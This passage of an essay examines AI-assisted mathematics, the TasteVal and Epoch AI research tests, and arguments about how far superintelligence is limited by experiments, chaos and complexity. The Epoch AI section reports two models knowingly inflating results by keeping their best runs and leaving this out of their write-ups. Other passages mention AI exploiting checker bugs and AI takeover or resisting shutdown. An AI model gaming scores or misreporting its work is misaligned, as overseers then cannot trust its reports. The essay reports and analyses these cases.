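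The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives their number to within about 1.8 × 10^10. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could not have proved it.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. None of the 650 ideas in its first round had worked. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

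Alpöge chose the direction, starting from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a counterpart of the hypothesis in a different number system. Part of Stepanov's argument has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he saw how two ideas worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what he could have done alone. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X repetitions of one construction, a step that Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins on October 6, about six weeks before the announcement.

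His choice of direction may have saved an enormous amount of search, much as pruning did in checkers. The failure in August doesn't show how much it saved, because Claude may also have improved in the meantime.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that such a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams considers the proof too long and too rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. So the proof is strong evidence that a machine and an expert can find something extremely rare, but it is not yet clear how far they had to go from known mathematics.

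### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had run the code successfully, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers went through the exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

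Proofs without a machine-readable version take much longer to check. Williams reports that a 900-page draft of another proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, became public within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it on November 24.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of Alpöge's proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version. The first proof was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary. The search had found a good enough proof, and shortening it was a separate and apparently much easier task.

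Listing candidates one by one could not have found even the short version. If each of its 76,000 lines had only two possible forms, there would be about 10^22,878 candidates, far more than the total of about 10^120 operations that Lloyd calculated for the visible universe.

A checker is also a program and can contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to. He had also written a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is sound. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof too, so f in the earlier formula is as close to zero as anyone knows how to make it.

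The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves no statements unproved, but hardly anyone can yet explain in ordinary mathematical terms why it works. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright.

### When the answer comes from an experiment

AI researchers cannot prove in advance that a new training method will work, so they have to train a model with it and measure the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose such experiments. Its eight research tasks included selecting training data and training small language models. The model under test decided what to try and how to interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent carried out the work. Each attempt allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor.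 At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

Efficiency here compares how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a final score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

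These gains did not come from radically new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and some changed a method's structure, but none contained a component without precedent in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this need not be a weakness of machines. It may only show that 40 hours on a single processor is too little to invent a new component, though enough to combine existing methods cleverly.

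The tasks gave unusually clear feedback. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and involved little random error. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score and how it worked from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts always had the score.

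Models did worse in an Epoch AI test that asked for a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a way of improving a trained language model. The test compared their results with a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

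Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of 100 identical runs follow a bell curve, chance alone will typically put the highest about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The models' own notes show that they knew keeping the best run would inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs and Fable 5's barely mentioned them, so the researchers had to check everything by hand. The strongest human attempts in TasteVal instead measured the random variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

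The two tests are not directly comparable. TasteVal's leading model was newer, and its human standard was the best of a few attempts. Epoch AI's standard was a successful published method, and we don't know how many other researchers had tried and failed to find something as good. A typical human team with 3,000 hours of computing might also have fallen short. But even two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not fully match it, though they did better. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text.

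### What a cheap checker changes

Suppose a search tries N candidates one after another, and each takes a time t to think of and a time c to check. The whole search takes

N(t + c).

If thinking becomes k times faster, this falls to N(t/k + c), so the speed-up can never exceed (t + c)/c. In TasteVal, an attempt could last up to 120 hours, including up to 40 on the graphics processor. If an attempt reached both limits, infinitely fast thinking and coding would cut its time to a third. A checker can test each lemma of a Lean proof on the same kind of computer that the model runs on, so c is small and shrinks as computers improve.

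A fast thinker can also reduce N by predicting which experiments will fail. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. Predicting no change in score gave an error of 0.61 on their scale. Because repeated runs of the same experiment gave different scores, even a forecaster who knew the average outcome exactly would have an error of about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. In a separate test, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while experiments ran or until it had written a large amount. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the margin of error included no gain.

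Experiments on AI are computations, so faster processors would shorten c as well as t. Faster processors would not shorten an experiment on bacteria unless somebody could replace the bacteria with an accurate simulation.

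## What the limits mean for forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence depend on how often a fast mind would have to wait for a real experiment, and on how much it could do without one. Some writers argue that chaos, computational complexity or a shortage of data would hold back even an extremely intelligent machine. Their critics mostly accept these limits, but think a machine subject to all of them could still be far more capable than people.

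### Low ceilings and ample headroom

Many forecasts assume that a superintelligence would vastly outperform humans at nearly everything. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question this for some skills. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a machine can hardly play it better. Predicting the weather on a particular day next year may be so hard that every mind is bad at it, which they call a low ceiling. Their superintelligence obeys the laws of physics but has unlimited computing power and memory, so any ceiling that applies to it also applies to weaker minds.

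These low limits on prediction come from chaos. Averages are often still predictable, as the climate is. But some chaotic systems can behave in several quite different ways depending on how they start, and in others the long-run averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson's most important example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of the whole brain. If the whole brain is chaotic, a superintelligence could not predict someone's thoughts far ahead, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Chaos would also make it harder to copy a brain in software. An emulation would normally replace each neuron with a simple model, which is a form of coarse-graining. But if tiny differences inside a neuron change what it does, the emulation may have to include the neuron's proteins, and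 perhaps their atoms.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that an AI could be far above humans without being omniscient. He expects people will eventually be able to build an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, each thinking at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies. In one day it would do as much thinking as today's eight billion people do in about 340 years, but it still couldn't predict next year's weather.

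Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks have ample room for improvement, but they disagree about how much it matters that others have little. These limits matter less when a plan can avoid relying on predictions. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out. Manipulation may not need long-range predictions either, because a manipulator can watch how someone reacts to each message and adjust the next one. Another commenter adds that chaos might still protect people who break off contact, since the manipulator could no longer adjust to their reactions.

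In a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) place "universal AI", the theoretical maximum of intelligence, at the end of the scale. The standard definition of universal AI is an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run such an agent exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem. But a real AI could fall far short of this ideal and still be far more intelligent than people.

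### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes two writers who draw conclusions about AI from it, the technologist Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft. Naam points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard. The reason is how steeply the work grows:

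| Work for a problem of size N | What a trillion-fold increase in computing allows |
|---|---|
| N | Problems a trillion times larger |
| N^2 | Problems a million times larger |
| N^3 | Problems 10,000 times larger |
| N^7 (a standard method for accurate molecular energies) | Problems 52 times larger |
| 1,000^N (every position of N electrons on a coarse grid) | Four more electrons |

Naam thinks designing minds is a problem of this kind. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam expects no runaway improvement.

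Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence simply by copying itself. Naam also gives each designer a fixed amount of computation. The result changes if designers can keep working and build on what came before. Suppose reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and a mind of intelligence I does I units of work a year. A small increase dI takes 2I dI units, so

2I dI = I dt, which gives dI/dt = 1/2.

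Intelligence then rises by half a unit a year indefinitely, or by 500 units a year if a thousand copies can share the work perfectly. If the difficulty grows with the cube instead, the rise slows but never stops. Steeply rising difficulty can therefore prevent an explosion and still allow a large lead over humans. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence in such units, let alone which exponent is right. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading defences of rapid self-improvement also rely on growth assumptions with too little support.

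Gwern breaks the wider argument into steps and thinks each one is weak. The first is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. The second is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals, which brings only slightly greater rewards. The third is that those rewards add up to little in the long run, however many such agents there are.

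Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and the cases people meet in practice can be much easier. For example, there are about 10^386,500 possible routes through 85,900 cities, yet researchers have found the shortest route for a problem of that size. For a map of 1.9 million cities, they had found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible by 2007. Naam's own examples include protein folding, where AlphaFold has since been very successful without an exact solution. Myhrvold suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems will always have work, but chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines now play both better than anyone.

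An agent can often avoid the hard problem. The US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted information by stealing keys and by planting devices in computers on their way to customers, without breaking the encryption's mathematics. Likewise, an AI that can't guess the cat's name in titotal's password example could look for another way into the account.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as how fast a computer performs each step, but these can matter. If the work grows with the cube of a problem's size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems ten times larger in the same time. An AI could also obtain more computers. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

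Small advantages can have large effects in a competition. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

per game. If there are no draws, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8 percent of the time. Advantages can also accumulate, as investment returns do. But not every advantage matters: perfect knowledge of six-piece endings hardly helped Stockfish.

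Gwern's objections refute the claim that complexity alone must keep the effects of AI small, but they don't show that the effects will be large. Gwern says that to establish a real limit on those effects, someone would have to work out how computing power affects performance on particular tasks and how that performance affects the world.

### Two barriers that fell in October 2026

Some barriers in complexity theory are only conjectures, so they may turn out not to exist. Two well-known conjectures of this kind were disproved in October 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, which takes about n² steps by the textbook method. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by the textbook methods. Many researchers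 had assumed that neither exponent could be reduced, because neither had been in decades.

Anthropic's Claude discovered an algorithm that reduces both exponents, presented in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into one about multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. The new algorithm adapts a multiplication method from 1982 by skipping the steps that affect only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed.

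The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of n numbers, this divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. With a billion numbers, that removes 1.6 percent of the steps, and halving the steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower on any real list.

Later that month, Majdoddin reduced the exponents to 1.9945 and 2.9945, also with Claude's help, in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026). This saves 11 percent of the work for a list of a billion numbers, but halving the work still requires a list of about 5 × 10^54 numbers, more than there are atoms in the Earth. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler algorithm for 3SUM that takes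 about five pages to explain. The paper also extended the algorithm to sums of any larger odd number of terms, a case that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

So barriers that experts had trusted for decades can fall, though in this case with almost no practical effect so far. The gains may grow, as they did after Volker Strassen reduced the exponent for multiplying two n-by-n tables from 3 to 2.81 in 1969. Later work has brought it below 2.372. Researchers had also linked many other problems to these two to show that those problems were hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the same links now carry the speed-up to them.

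None of this affects problems whose known solutions take exponential time. One example is deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. A method that took 1.99^n steps would refute another conjecture, the strong exponential time hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would only reduce the roughly 10^301 steps by a factor of 150. Other limits are theorems, such as the impossibility of a general test for whether programs halt, so no discovery can remove them.

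### Simulations that need data

A better algorithm can't supply missing measurements. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. He thinks people who expect superintelligence to suddenly transform the world have drawn the wrong lesson from computer chess. A chess program can practise on any number of perfectly accurate games because the rules of chess are complete, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell or an economy.

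His argument fits simulated music markets, which are only as good as their model of the listeners. It is weaker where scientists know the laws and have enough computing power to do the calculation. For example, neural networks can learn how electrons behave in small molecules from the Schrödinger equation alone. Another reader accepts that a superintelligence would need outside data but expects it to build much better simulations than people can from the same amount of data.

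Suppose there are a million equally likely explanations for something, exactly one is right, and every experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500,000 experiments on average, or nearly 1,400 years at one a day. Choosing each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations cuts this to 20 experiments, or 20 days, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. But no mind, however intelligent, can reliably find the right one with fewer than 20 yes-or-no answers. To go faster, it would need to run experiments at the same time or use an instrument that gives more information each time.

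In an earlier Understanding AI essay, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, Lee argued that knowing what to do isn't enough either. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful bomb. But building one took tens of thousands of people, billions of dollars and six years, and he did not get to decide how it would be used. Lee attributes human power mainly to large societies of specialists with tools, not to the intelligence of individuals.

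This argument is a good reply to Gwern's observation that humans have remade the Earth with only about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. It is less reassuring about an AI that can run as millions of copies, because the copies could specialise too. They would still need factories, laboratories and robots. Lee expected that robots able to maintain the world's infrastructure would take decades to develop, and that any AI takeover would therefore be gradual.

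### Amodei's five limiting factors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a middle position. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he thinks more intelligence can be equally useless when something else is in short supply. He lists five such limits:

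| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | A very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow the use of new inventions |
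| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy |

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments must be done one after another.

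His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes in general. Such delays may look avoidable partly because of hindsight. For every neglected idea that worked, there may have been many that looked just as promising and would have failed, and often only experiments can tell them apart.

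A tenfold increase in research speed also requires more than fast thinking. If researchers spend half of a project's time waiting for experiments, they would have to cut that waiting to a fifth of its original length even if they could think infinitely fast. They could do this by running fewer rounds of experiments, running more experiments at once or inventing quicker ones.

Ageing is the hardest of Amodei's examples. He thinks AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but it could take decades to show that a drug against ageing makes people live longer. He guesses that the most important requirement might be a reliable measurement of how fast a person is ageing, which would let researchers test drugs quickly. But a search through millions of drugs could find one that improves the measurement without extending life, just as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring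 programs. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how long people with different measurements lived. Some of that information may exist in old records, and the rest would take years to collect.

Some critics object that Amodei's forecast underestimates how much AI could improve within those five to ten years. AIs might become far more intelligent and numerous than he assumes, and have robots to run their laboratories. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the other limits would reduce the effect. Robots could start experiments sooner and run thousands at once, but they couldn't make a mouse age faster. Their objection is therefore strongest where experiments can run in parallel, or where a new method can replace a slow one.

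Amodei has since argued, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that such an AI is only a few years away. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concentrates on human constraints. In it he points out that AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, and he compares political institutions to a wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, machines are now smarter than people, yet the world remains much the same, and there are slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago. That fits Amodei's list, but it would also fit an ordinary delay before a new technology has its main effects.

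### What recent forecasts can show

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

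This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some intellectual task is beyond AI. It is much weaker evidence of how AI will do at work that has to wait for experiments. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem almost at once, so a model can practise on similar problems millions of times without any laboratory experiments. The work on 3SUM and the Riemann hypothesis didn't need any either.

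Some of the forecasts Todd reviewed concern the wider world. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Customers adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, which suggests the human constraints Amodei describes are weaker in some markets than many people thought. But software can spread as fast as people will pay for it, whereas a ten-year study that began in 2025 can't finish before 2035.

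Better prediction can still make experiments more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. If AI raised this to one in two, researchers could get five times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials. Each trial would last just as long, though, unless the drugs also had larger effects. Amodei points out that much of the delay in trials comes from drugs that barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. To see whether AI is speeding up biology as he predicts, forecasters would have to track the time from an idea to a confirmed result, because they can't infer it from AI's success at mathematics.

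### Would a superintelligence keep humans to study them?

Some people find hope for humanity in the limits of simulation. The essay *AI Needs Us?* uses Michael Berry's billiard balls to argue that a superintelligence would preserve humans because it couldn't simulate what they will do. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The AI wants to know something about humans.
2. It can't find this out by simulation.
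3. Keeping humans alive is a better way to find out than any alternative, and worth the cost.
4. The AI learns more if it lets humans live reasonably well.

The claim about simulation is the only one that concerns computation, and it is plausible if the AI wants to know exactly what people will do. For example, no simulation is likely to reveal which song will be popular in 50 years. If the AI only wants to know how people typically behave, sampling may be enough, though the AI would need to check its simulations against some real people.

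Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reply that few goals make humans the best thing to study. An AI that wanted to prove theorems or build as many machines as possible would have little use for facts about people. Even an AI that loved complexity or surprise could probably design something more complex and surprising than us. Humans would be the best subject only for an AI with an unusual goal, such as an interest in human culture.

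An AI's interest in humans might not protect many of them either. Lenski's team values its bacteria because nobody can simulate what they will do next, yet each day it continues the experiment with only a hundredth of each culture, and it keeps some other bacteria frozen. An AI with a similar attitude to people might keep a few thousand of them, or only their DNA and records. It might also learn more by putting them through harsh experiments than by letting them live as they choose.

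A cautious AI might still keep humanity alive because it can't be sure what it will want to know later, and extinction would be permanent. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the rest might give up very little by leaving us our share. But an AI that put no value on humans or on what it could learn from them would have no reason to give up even that much. It might also worry that people would switch it off or build a rival.

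Lee suggests that an AI might need people to repair the power lines and data centres it runs on, a reason unrelated to simulation. That would protect humans only until robots could do the repairs.

Whether an AI would keep or study people depends on what it values. If it cared about people for their own sake, it would keep them even if it could simulate them perfectly. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to study them, even if it couldn't predict anything they did.
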